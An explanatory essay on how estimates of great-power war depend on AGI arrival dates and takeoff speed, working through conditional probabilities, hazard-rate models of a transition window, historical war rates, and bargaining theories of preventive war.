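# How estimates of great-power war depend on when AGI arrives and how fast it develops

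## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some forecasters' estimates of the chance of a war between great powers depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and how quickly AI improves around that time. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A single AGI system could, for example, do the jobs of a tax lawyer and a chip designer as well as people do them now. These forecasters combine a background risk of war with an added risk in the few years around AGI's arrival, then average over the possible arrival dates.

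Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a forecaster can give two different probabilities of the same war without contradicting herself. MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* In November 2025, the combined forecast of 575 people was 15%. Suppose one of them agrees with that figure but puts the chance at 24% (an invented number) if AGI arrives before 2035. Her two figures are consistent because the 15% also covers the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive by then.

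### Probability with a condition and without one

A commuter is late for work on half the days when the railway cancels her train, and on one day in twenty when the train runs. The 50% and the 5% are conditional probabilities: each is the chance of one thing supposing that another is true. If the railway cancels one train in ten, then on a morning when she has not yet checked the departures her chance of being late is

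0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%.

That is the unconditional probability, in which each case has a weight equal to its likelihood.

The war figures work the same way. If the forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2035, and war a 9% chance if it doesn't, her overall figure is 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 9% = 15%. Her 24% and 15% estimates would contradict each other only if she thought AGI before 2035 was more than 62.5% likely, because 62.5% of 24% is already 15%, even if war were impossible without AGI by then.

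The difference between two conditional probabilities does not necessarily measure the effect of the condition. For example, early AGI might be a sign of a fierce race between Washington and Beijing, and the race itself could raise the risk of war. AGI therefore may not account for the whole 15-point gap between 9% and 24%.

Published conditional forecasts exist, though mostly for other events. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* how likely an AI-related catastrophe is that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. One Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, links war to AGI directly. Its median was 10% from 36 forecasters in November 2024, and a year later a list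 beside a question that will_aldred (2024) posted showed it at 8%. The gap between that 8% and the 15% for a US–China war doesn't show that AGI makes war less likely, because a world war is much rarer than a war between two countries, and the World War III question closes five years after AGI, whenever that is, instead of in 2035.

### Why a state might fight over AGI

People usually link AGI to war because a state may fear that its rival's lead will become permanent. Stephen Clare makes this argument in *Great power conflict*, a profile published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. AI that can do most human jobs could make one country's economy grow at an unprecedented rate. It could also design weapons and run much of an army. A narrower capability, such as tracking or disabling a rival's nuclear missiles, might be enough to alarm that rival. A government that expects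 its rival to gain such abilities and leave it helpless has a reason to attack before that happens.

Such a government most fears a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or coalition can resist the state that holds it. The ability to disable every opposing nuclear weapon before launch would probably give a country this advantage, while somewhat better drones would not.

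A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, for example because its neighbour's army will be twice the size in ten years. A pre-emptive strike is a response to an attack that the striker thinks is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute how close an Egyptian attack was. The fear about AGI is of a preventive war, in which a state attacks because of its rival's future strength, even though the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. Some writers mix up the two terms. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum essay, uses "pre-emptive strike" to mean an attack by a weaker state on a rival that is permanently pulling ahead.

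How long a rival has to act depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. This could take months or decades. According to the same essay, a very fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because the weaker state could do little to stop the leader. That is far from obvious, and it depends on what the weaker state expects and when.

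The other unknown is AGI's arrival date. A timeline distribution is a forecaster's probabilities for when AGI will arrive, including the chance that it never does. The invented forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2035 might put another 40% on the years from then to 2100, and the last 20% on later or never. The Forecasting Research Institute collected AGI timelines from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) for *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

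AI could also make war more likely without AGI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a 2026 survey with 362 responses, most from North America. The respondents thought that AI in military systems makes great-power conflict more likely, through loss of control of autonomous weapons, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. Those dangers depend on what armed forces deploy and have no particular link to when AGI arrives.

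### Which wars count

A great-power war is direct armed conflict between two or more of the most powerful states, as there would be if American and Chinese forces fought over Taiwan. American arms shipments to a country at war with Russia don't count as great-power war.

Forecasters define great-power war differently. Clare counts the United States, China, Russia and India as great powers, and estimates the chance of a war with at least one of them on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A Metaculus question he cites covers any two of the ten biggest military spenders. They count as at war if one side occupies territory and there are 250 casualties, or if the media describe them as at war. Another Metaculus question, on a third world war, requires more than 10 million deaths.

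These thresholds are far apart, and a war that passes a low one may grow to almost any size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7,900 battle deaths for interstate wars since 1823, compared with 16.6 million for the Second World War. It also finds that fighting in an armed conflict is about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier from one year to the next as it is to subside by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but interstate wars did not.

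### What the historical record gives

Any of these estimates needs a baseline, the annual risk of great-power war outside the dangerous period around AGI. The simplest way to get one is to count past wars. There have been about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, a figure Clare takes from *Only the Dead* (2019) by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. That rate implies a 2% chance each year. If it stays constant, the probability of at least one war between 2023 and 2100 is 1 − 0.98^77, or about 79%.

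The count is less solid than it looks. It comes from lists of "general wars", which by the political scientist Jack Levy's definition involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths per million of population. Clare's own forecast has a far lower bar. The Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953, clears that bar easily, yet it does not appear among the two a century. A count of wars that fit the forecast would therefore come out higher, and the long peace since 1945 would have at least one break in it. (There is some slack in the other direction too. Levy reviewed seven lists of general wars, and they average 1.5 a century.)

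It is harder to know whether the old rate still holds. At 2% a year, the chance of no general war in the 77 years after 1945 was about 21%, which is low but far from low enough to prove that something changed. People who think the risk has fallen point to nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Nuclear deterrence is a more plausible explanation than democracy, which can't explain much because the Soviet Union was not a democracy and neither China nor Russia is one today.

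Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the pattern of war had changed, using the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. New wars came 1.91 years apart on average, and the gaps fit a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year however long the peace has lasted. Ten large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, but only five began between 1940 and 2003. To see whether chance could explain the drop, he repeatedly simulated the history of war, keeping the real starting years but drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant evidence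 of a safer world.

With so few large wars, though, a test of this kind could easily miss a modest change. It also covers all interstate wars, not just those between great powers. Clauset raises the possibility that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia offset peace among the European powers, in which case a steady world rate could hide a real fall among the great powers. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) offers some support for this possibility. Conflicts start at a constant rate worldwide, but the gaps between conflicts for any pair of states follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. Under that pattern, a pair that has kept the peace for decades is less likely to fight next year than a pair that fought recently.

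Braumoeller instead counted the clashes each year in which both sides fired, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars, and the rate fell only around 2000. But great-power wars are such a small share of all clashes that a fall in them might not noticeably change the rate.

The evidence is even thinner for the largest conflicts. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait for a conflict with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years, or 52 years after rescaling past casualties to today's population. If such conflicts occur at a constant rate, the probability of seventy years without one is about 60% using the first figure and 26% using the second. Some researchers do find a break in the record. Several studies reviewed in *Decline of war or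 end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) place a possible change around 1950, and one also names 1965. In 2025, Clauset and colleagues still described claims of a lasting trend as "controversial".

Clare's response, in a calculation he made before his present forecast, was to give both views some weight. He started with 65% on the view that the risk is still 2% a year and 35% on the view that it fell for good after 1945. Then he updated on the 77 years of peace. The constant-risk view gave that peace a probability of 0.21, and his results imply about 0.72 on the other view, so the new weight on constant risk is

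(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.72) ≈ 0.35.

The weight on constant risk, the view that the old rate of war continues, has fallen from two-thirds to one-third, and the more hopeful view now has the other two-thirds. This gives a 45% chance of a major war by 2100 and 22% by 2050. The more hopeful view implies a risk of about 0.4% a year, a fifth of the old rate, but the combined estimate stays high because a third of the weight is still on constant risk. Starting with 80% on constant risk gives 55% by 2100, and starting with 40% gives 35%.

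### From forecasts to a yearly rate

Clare's main forecast is higher than his calculation. He puts the chance of a great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years, and in the note that defines the event he says about 30% before 2050. This is his judgement, based on history, the statistical models and other people's forecasts. In June 2023, Metaculus put the chance of a US–China war at 17% and a China–India war at 19%, both before 2035, and a US–Russia war at 20% before 2050. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such war would be 46%. If they overlapped as far as possible, it would be 20%. One in three is a reasonable estimate between the two.

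A model of war risk usually needs a hazard rate, the chance per year that war begins given that it has not begun yet. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of no war in 30 years is e^(−30h). Setting that equal to two-thirds gives

h = −ln(2/3) / 30 ≈ 0.0135,

or about 1.35% a year. Simply dividing one-third by 30 gives 1.11%, which is too low, because a war can be the first in year twenty only if the previous nineteen years were peaceful. The same conversion puts the other estimates on a common scale, though it does nothing about the differences in what they count.

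| Source | Event | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, historical count | General war | Two a century | 2% |
| 80,000 Hours, weighted calculation | Major great-power war | 45% by 2100 | 0.78% |
| 80,000 Hours, main forecast | 1,000 battle deaths in a year, a great power on each side | One in three over 30 years | 1.35% |
| 80,000 Hours, citing Metaculus in March 2023 | World war with over 10 million deaths | 20% before 2050 | 0.83% |
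| MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, November 2025 | US–China war | 15% before 2035 | 1.8% |

The last row gives a higher yearly rate for war between one pair of great powers than Clare gives for war between any pair, though the first cannot be more likely than the second. Metaculus users may expect the next decade to be more dangerous than later ones, or they may just be more pessimistic than Clare. Their forecasts are also not fully consistent with each other. On the same day in November 2025, the site also showed a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2050, based on far fewer forecasters, which would leave no risk between 2035 and 2050. Yearly rates from such sources are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

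Another problem with using 1.35% as a baseline is that Clare's forecast of one in three already includes some risk from AI. He lists AI among his reasons for thinking war likely but does not say how much of the total it accounts for. Treating 1.35% as the risk in ordinary years and then adding an extra risk for the years around AGI therefore counts part of the AI risk twice. The weighted calculation avoids this because it uses only past wars. But its 0.78% is for bigger wars, and subtracting it from 1.35% would not isolate AI's contribution, because Clare's forecast also reflects present tensions over Taiwan and Ukraine.

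## A steady risk and a risk concentrated in a few years

Each yearly rate in the table above is constant over time. If AGI brings a few years of unusual danger, a forecaster needs a hazard rate that can rise and fall.

### Turning a changing rate into a probability

If the hazard rate is 6% a year, each month that begins in peace has about a 0.5% chance of war. The chance of twelve peaceful months is then about 0.995^12, or 94.16%. Using days or hours instead of months brings the result closer to e^(−0.06), which is 94.18%. The chance of war during the year is therefore about 5.8%, slightly below the hazard rate.

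The same method works when the rate changes. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) the chance that peace has lasted until then. Over a short interval Δt, a world at peace stays at peace with probability 1 − h(t)Δt, so

S(t + Δt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δt).

As the interval shrinks, this becomes the differential equation dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). The world starts at peace, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is S(t) = e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t (its integral). H is the cumulative hazard, and the chance of war by time t is

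P = 1 − e^(−H).

H is the area under the graph of the hazard rate over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same formula for catastrophes that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Such a catastrophe can happen only once, but a great-power war could happen more than once, so here P means the chance of at least one war.

The chance of war over several periods depends on the sum of their cumulative hazards (H), not the sum of their probabilities. A decade with H = 0.5 has a 39.3% chance of war. Two such decades have H = 1 and a 63.2% chance, which is less than twice the chance for one. The order of the years doesn't affect the total. If one year in twenty is dangerous and the rest are quiet, the 20-year probability is the same whether the dangerous year comes first or last.

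### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from passing from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk begins only with the change, and its total doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes.

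People exposed to a state risk have a reason to get out of it quickly, but there is no general rule about whether to hurry through a step risk. A player of Russian roulette faces the same danger whether he pulls the trigger today or next year. Similarly, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, faster technological progress only brings the experiments forward. If the danger instead comes from time spent at a risky level of technology, faster progress reduces it.

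The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks" in *The Precipice* (2020). Andy Fitch, interviewing him about the book, asked for examples of state risks to deal with as fast as possible and transition risks to manage more slowly. Ord described humanity as walking along a narrow ledge, a uniquely dangerous stretch of its journey, rather than sorting the dangers into two groups. Both staying on a ledge longer and running along it increase the danger.

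The risk of war around AGI resembles both a step risk and a state risk. It resembles a step risk because the world goes through AGI's arrival only once, and a state risk because every extra month of that transition gives a frightened government more time to decide to attack. The background risk of great-power war is more clearly a state risk, since it builds up for as long as there are great powers able to fight.

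### A model with three rates

A simple model of these risks has three hazard rates: a baseline before the transition window opens, a higher rate during the window, and a third rate after it closes. The window runs from when a rival can see a decisive AI lead coming until attacking can no longer prevent that lead.

All the numbers here are illustrative. The baseline risk is 1% a year, a round figure between the 0.78% and 1.35% from Clare's estimates. The window lasts three years and adds 5 percentage points to the annual risk, because a state that expects to lose power has a reason to attack. Nobody has measured the window's length or the added risk. For now, the risk returns to 1% a year after the window.

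If b is the baseline, w the added hazard, L the length of the window, s the number of years until it opens and a the hazard afterwards, the cumulative hazard over T years is

H = b × (s + L) + w × L + a × (T − s − L),

provided the whole window falls within the T years.

Inside the window the hazard is 6% a year, so H = 3 × 0.06 = 0.18, and the chance of war is 16.5%, assuming the world is still at peace when the window opens. At the baseline rate, the chance over the same three years would be 3.0%.

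Over 20 years with no window, H = 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 and the chance of war is 18.1%. If the whole window falls within the 20 years, H rises by 3 × 0.05 to 0.35 and the chance is 29.5%, an increase of 11.4 percentage points. The added hazard alone would give a 13.9% chance of war, but the increase is smaller because in some of those cases the baseline risk would have led to a war anyway.

The timing of the window doesn't affect the 20-year risk, but it matters a great deal for a shorter forecast. Suppose the window covers years 8 to 10, but a forecaster spreads the added risk evenly over the 20 years. She adds 0.75 percentage points (0.15 divided by 20) to each year's hazard, which gives a constant 1.75% a year. Each five-year figure below assumes that the period begins in peace.

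| Period | Window in years 8–10 | Added risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Years 6–10 | 18.1% | 8.4% |
| Years 11–15 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Years 16–20 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| All 20 years | 29.5% | 29.5% |

Her 20-year figure is right, but three of her four five-year figures are about 70% too high, and the fourth, for the dangerous period, is less than half what it should be. Moving the five-year period doesn't help much. If it includes one year of the window, the chance of war is 9.5%, and if it includes two, 13.9%. Her 8.4% would be right only for a period that included nine months of the window. A forecaster who doesn't know when AGI will arrive has to average over such cases, which flattens the peak in risk but doesn't justify leaving it out.

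Converting Clare's one-in-three chance over 30 years into 1.35% a year makes the same mistake of spreading whatever AI risk his forecast contains evenly across the period. The annual figure works for comparing long-run totals, but multiplying it by five doesn't give his forecast for the next five years.

The effect of a longer window depends on whether the added danger is a state risk or a step risk, so anyone who varies the window's length has to specify what happens to the yearly rate. If the danger is a state risk, a window of six years instead of three still adds 5 points a year, which raises H to 0.50 and the 20-year chance of war to 39.3%. If it is a pure step risk, the longer window spreads the same 0.15 over six years, at 2.5 points a year, and the chance of war stays at 29.5%. The true figure could also lie outside this range, because a slower transition might be calm enough to lower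 the total risk or confusing enough to raise it further.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. He was comparing threats to humanity's whole future. For great-power war, the two kinds of risk are much closer in size. In the model, the window adds as much cumulative hazard as 15 ordinary years.

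### What opens and closes the window

The definition of the window is less precise than it sounds because it depends on when a rival sees a decisive lead coming, and no one can announce that moment the way a company announces a new model.

The years of concentrated risk could begin well before AGI exists. According to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to all-out war, a rival may have a reason to attack while the leader is still developing technology for disabling nuclear forces. The rival's decision would then depend on its forecast of AI progress, and such forecasts vary by decades.

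A rival also needs evidence to base its forecast on, a problem the political scientist Sarah Kreps discusses in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Spies and satellites can count missiles, but much of the important progress in AI is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders find hard to assess. They can estimate roughly how strong an AI system is from published test results, the scale of training and the energy a data centre uses, but they cannot tell from these whether it is about to give its owner a decisive military lead.

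Automated AI research might be a better marker. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months could start to grow quickly. But this work happens inside companies, and even their own governments may struggle to follow it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, lists proposals for the United States to make automated AI research more transparent and to improve the state's ability to understand it. Beijing may see even less than Washington of what happens in American laboratories. The window could then open late, after a sudden discovery, or open on a false alarm when the leader is nowhere near a decisive advantage. The newsletter also lists a proposal to extend the American lead so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. A Chinese planner could easily see that as an attempt to gain the decisive advantage she fears.

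The window's closing date is no easier to fix. The window might close when the leader deploys AGI in its economy and armed forces, since a system still being tested in a laboratory doesn't yet protect its owner from attack. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that under many assumptions the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. That argument concerns the technology's safety and its benefits for people alive today, not war. But such a pause could prolong the window, because the rival would know that the leader had AGI while there was still time to act. In the model, extending the window by six months at a risk of 6% a year raises the chance of war within it from 16.5% to 18.9%.

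By definition, deployment closes the window only if the rival has lost any chance of stopping the leader. An ordinary commercial release might not meet that condition, because an attack could still work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the paper on growth and existential risk, thinks AI could give a country that much of a lead. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will give "a decisive military advantage".

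James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, doubts that any lead in AI would leave a nuclear-armed rival helpless. An attacker trying to destroy a well-protected nuclear force in one strike needs an enormous number of things to go right at once, and can't rehearse. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or randomise its moves. If missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs past governments trying hard to stop them. Even a country with vastly better AI would therefore risk losing some of its own cities if it attacked.

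If Fearon is right, and leaders agree with him, the added hazard could be close to zero, because a weaker state has less reason to start a war if it will still be able to deter the stronger one afterwards. But he allows that AI might weaken nuclear forces as currently deployed, and that a race to restore them would bring its own dangers. His argument also doesn't cover every reason a state might fear falling behind. Being able to destroy American cities wouldn't stop China from losing influence or trade.

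Leaders may also not believe him. Karl Mueller, in another chapter, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, even if they are wrong. A government might start a preventive war to stop a disarming strike that was never possible. When the window opens and closes therefore depends partly on what each government believes, and governments may disagree. Russia's government could conclude that it is already too late to stop the leading state while China's still thinks it has two years.

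A forecaster who isn't sure the window will exist can average the 20-year figures with and without it, weighted by the probability she gives each case. If she gives the window even odds, her figure is halfway between 18.1% and 29.5%, or 23.8%.

### The ambiguous years or the race

Contributors to the volume disagree about when the danger is greatest. Kreps thinks it is in the years before AGI, when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but no government can tell how far its rivals have got. States that can't tell whether a rival's new system is for attack or defence tend to assume the worst. They build up their own forces, which alarms the rival, and each side starts to worry that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy. The longer this goes on, the more chances there are for a mistake. She concludes that faster development could be safer if the main governments can see enough of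 it.

She also expects AGI itself to help. A government considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move, and rivals who ran similar simulations might at least agree on what would probably happen next. If so, the dangerous period would begin to end when AGI arrives.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, thinks the danger comes from the race. He argues that companies already cut corners to stay ahead, and that outside testers now often get days or weeks with new models, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months. He expects armed forces to come under the same pressure. Opposing automated systems could react to each other so fast that serious fighting starts before anyone can intervene, which he calls a "flash war". He also fears that a state will attack to stop a rival from getting AI that could cancel out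 its nuclear deterrent. He calls this a pre-emptive war, though it is a preventive one in the sense used here. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas like mutually assured destruction and set up ways to talk to each other. With AI, the point of no return might come within weeks or months, or leaders might believe it will.

Part of this disagreement is about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless people made a serious effort to prevent it. Twenty years of uncertainty would be a good reason to worry about uncertainty itself, but someone who expects only two years will worry more about haste.

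Their fears could even lead to the same 20-year forecast. Neither of them gives numbers, but suppose the ambiguous years add 1 percentage point to the annual hazard for 15 years, which adds 0.15 to the cumulative hazard. A three-month crisis adds the same amount if it raises the annual hazard by 60 points while it lasts. Either way, the chance of war over 20 years is 29.5%, so that figure alone doesn't show what the two sides disagree about. But if the ambiguous period has already begun, the chance of war in the next five years is 9.5%. With a three-month crisis instead, it is 18.1% if the crisis falls within those years and 4.9% if it doesn't.

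Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, and she assumes a moderate amount of it. She admits that an open state may lose out to a secretive one. The volume's editors see transparency as one of the questions that will decide the dispute, since fierce competition may itself lead governments to hide their progress. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe.

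Her historical example also supports the opposite conclusion. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, which she cites to show what deep uncertainty does to rivals, all came after the United States had the bomb. One of them, the Korean War, was a great-power war. If AGI follows the nuclear pattern, its arrival won't end the dangerous period. Kreps can reply that AGI, unlike the bomb, might help leaders understand their enemies. That is possible, but leaders would have to trust its assessments in the middle of a crisis, and she accepts that they might trust them too much.

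Brundage makes a stronger case about haste than about war. His evidence for corner-cutting comes from companies releasing commercial products, whose mistakes usually cause only embarrassment. A government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power has far more reason to be careful. Still, both authors want rivals to see more of each other's AI development, and Brundage's plan for common safety standards would fail without a way to check who was following them.

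### The hazard after the window

The 29.5% estimate is based on the assumption that the risk of war returns to normal once the window closes. This assumption can affect the estimate more than anything inside the window. If the window covers years 3 to 5, the cumulative hazard by the end of year 5 is 5 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.20. The amount added over the other 15 years depends entirely on the annual hazard after the window.

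| Yearly hazard after year 5 | Chance of war over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% |
| 0.1% | 19.3% |
| 1% | 29.5% |
| 2% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 81.7% |

If war becomes impossible after the window, the 20-year chance is 18.1%, the same as with no AGI. The window adds 0.15 to the cumulative hazard, and the 15 years without risk that follow subtract 0.15. A forecaster could therefore believe that AGI brings three very dangerous years and still give the same 20-year figure as someone who thinks AGI will never arrive.

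The two figures match only because the forecast covers 20 years. The chance of war with AGI is still 18.1% over ten years or fifty, while the chance without it rises from 9.5% over ten years to 39.3% over fifty. The same beliefs can therefore make AGI look dangerous, neutral or beneficial, depending on the length of the forecast.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the yearly risk of existential catastrophe never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however small that risk is. Likewise, at a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one great-power war is 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. On such long timescales, the few years around AGI matter much less than whether the risk falls afterwards.

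There is little agreement on whether the hazard of great-power war would return to its baseline after the race for AGI. It could fall below the baseline if forecasting improves as Kreps hopes. It could stay above it if armed forces keep using automated systems, which could set off the flash wars Brundage describes. On Fearon's view, the hazard might not change much, because nuclear weapons would still deter the great powers from invading each other. He worries more about terrorists with biological weapons and campaigns to turn societies against themselves, neither of which is a great-power war.

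Most of the world might be worse off even if the hazard of great-power war fell to zero. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, great-power war might end because no other great powers were left.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do offer a reason for optimism. In their model, technology first makes the world more dangerous and then safer, because richer people will give up more consumption to protect what they have. This is hard to apply to war because the model has a single planner making the choices, while rival governments choose separately. Each could spend more on its own safety as it gets richer, for example on missile defences, and make the other feel less safe.

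Possible increases and decreases in the hazard don't cancel out, so it would be a mistake to deal with this uncertainty by assuming that the hazard stays the same. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts from the rough assumption that AI is as likely to cut the yearly risk of war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. If these changes apply to the years after the window, the table gives a 19.3% chance of war for the lower hazard and 81.7% for the higher one. The average is 50.5%, compared with 29.5% for a hazard that returns to normal.

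## When an expected shift in power makes war rational

The added risk in the three-rate model comes from a state's fear of losing power, but that fear alone doesn't explain a war. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so a state worried about its rival's future strength would usually do better to make a deal while it can.

### Why states don't always make a deal

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to that state and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to its rival. If the rival hands over 48 without a fight, it keeps 52, which is 20 more than it could expect from war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a model like this to show that a state which knows its enemy's strength and aims would always rather concede than fight, however much it has to give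 up.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that rational governments fail to make such deals, and fight instead, for essentially two reasons: they hide information from each other, and they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain.

Hidden information can lead to war, as it did between Russia and Japan. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a secret AI breakthrough would face the same choice between convincing its rival of its strength and keeping its advantage.

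But better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because it had learned that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Kreps hopes that more transparency about AI would calm rivals, but for the same reason it would do so only if what they saw was reassuring.

A bargain can also fail between fully informed sides if one of them will later be able to break it and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers in a town with no effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise of peace.

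In his version for states, a large advantage from striking first can rule out every stable agreement. Suppose a state wins 70% of the time if it attacks and 40% if its rival attacks first, and war costs each side 10% of what they are fighting over. The state will attack unless a deal gives it at least 60% of the stake, and its rival will attack unless it gets at least 50%. These demands total 110%, so no division satisfies both. In general, no stable agreement exists when the gap between a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if its rival does (here 30 points) exceeds the combined cost of war (20 points).

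Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. He finds no sign of it even in July 1914, when European governments greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first. He thinks fear of future weakness is a more common motive, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's sweeping claim about Europe that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Powell showed that pre-emptive and preventive wars have a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power. The shift would come from the enemy striking first in a pre-emptive war, and from economic growth or new weapons in a preventive one. He finds the same cause in disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967.

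### The test for a preventive war

The argument needs four assumptions:

- Two states share a stake that yields 1 unit of benefit a year, and a war would decide for good who gets all of it.
- The declining state's chance of winning is p this year and will be q, a lower figure, next year.
- The most the rising state can offer this year is the whole of this year's benefit.
- Next year the rising state will offer only just enough to make war not worth fighting, and it can't bind itself now to offer more.

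The last of these is the commitment problem. A promise by the rising state to be generous next year would prevent the war if it were believable, but the rising state would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger.

Future benefits count for less than present ones. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, a benefit next year is worth 95% of the same benefit now, and a stake that yields 1 a year forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 today. If war costs the declining state C, it does better by attacking now when

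p / (1 − δ) − C > 1 + δ × [q / (1 − δ) − C].

The left side is the value of war now. The right side is the most that peace can yield, which is the whole stake this year plus the discounted value of being able to fight next year.

Suppose the declining state has a 50% chance of winning and war would cost it 5. War now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5. If its chance will fall by 2 points to 48%, war next year will be worth 4.6, and peace now is worth 1 + 0.95 × 4.6 = 5.37, so it keeps the peace. If its chance will fall by 5 points to 45%, war next year will be worth only 4, and peace now is worth 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8, so it attacks. War becomes the better choice when the expected fall exceeds a threshold just under 4 points.

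The figures 2 and 5 aren't forecasts, and the line between them depends heavily on the assumption that the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Suppose the rising state would also lose 5 by fighting, and the two sides would split the savings equally next year. After a 5-point fall in its chance of winning, the declining state would then have 9 next year instead of 4. Peace would be worth 9.55 to it, so it would have no reason to attack. Its chance of winning would have to fall by about 29 points in a single year before war became the better choice. Ordinary economic growth doesn't shift power that fast, but AGI might if it gave its owner the military lead that Aschenbrenner expects.

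The example also takes for granted that the declining state notices the shift in time to attack, which depends on the speed of takeoff.

### Slow shifts, and bargains over speed

The political scientist Colin Krainin argues that slow shifts in power, as well as fast ones, can cause war, because many small losses can add up to more than any believable concession can make up for.

The bargaining terms most favourable to peace give the declining state everything except what the rising state could win by fighting. If each side would lose only 1 by fighting, war now is worth 9 to the declining state. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 5 points just once, the rising state could get 10 by fighting next year, or 9.5 in today's terms. That leaves 10.5 of the total 20 for the declining state, so it does better by keeping the peace. If the fall instead continues at 5 points a year for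 eight years, the rising state will end up with a 90% chance of winning, and war will then be worth 17 to it, or 11.3 in today's terms. That leaves at most 8.7 for the declining state, so it does better by attacking now, even if its rival offers it the whole stake for all eight years.

So a takeoff that lasts a decade could still give a rival a motive for war. The motive would probably be weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because the rival's government would have to trust a forecast eight years ahead. In the meantime, it could build its own AI, find allies or steal the leading country's designs, and it would have several later chances to attack if none of that worked.

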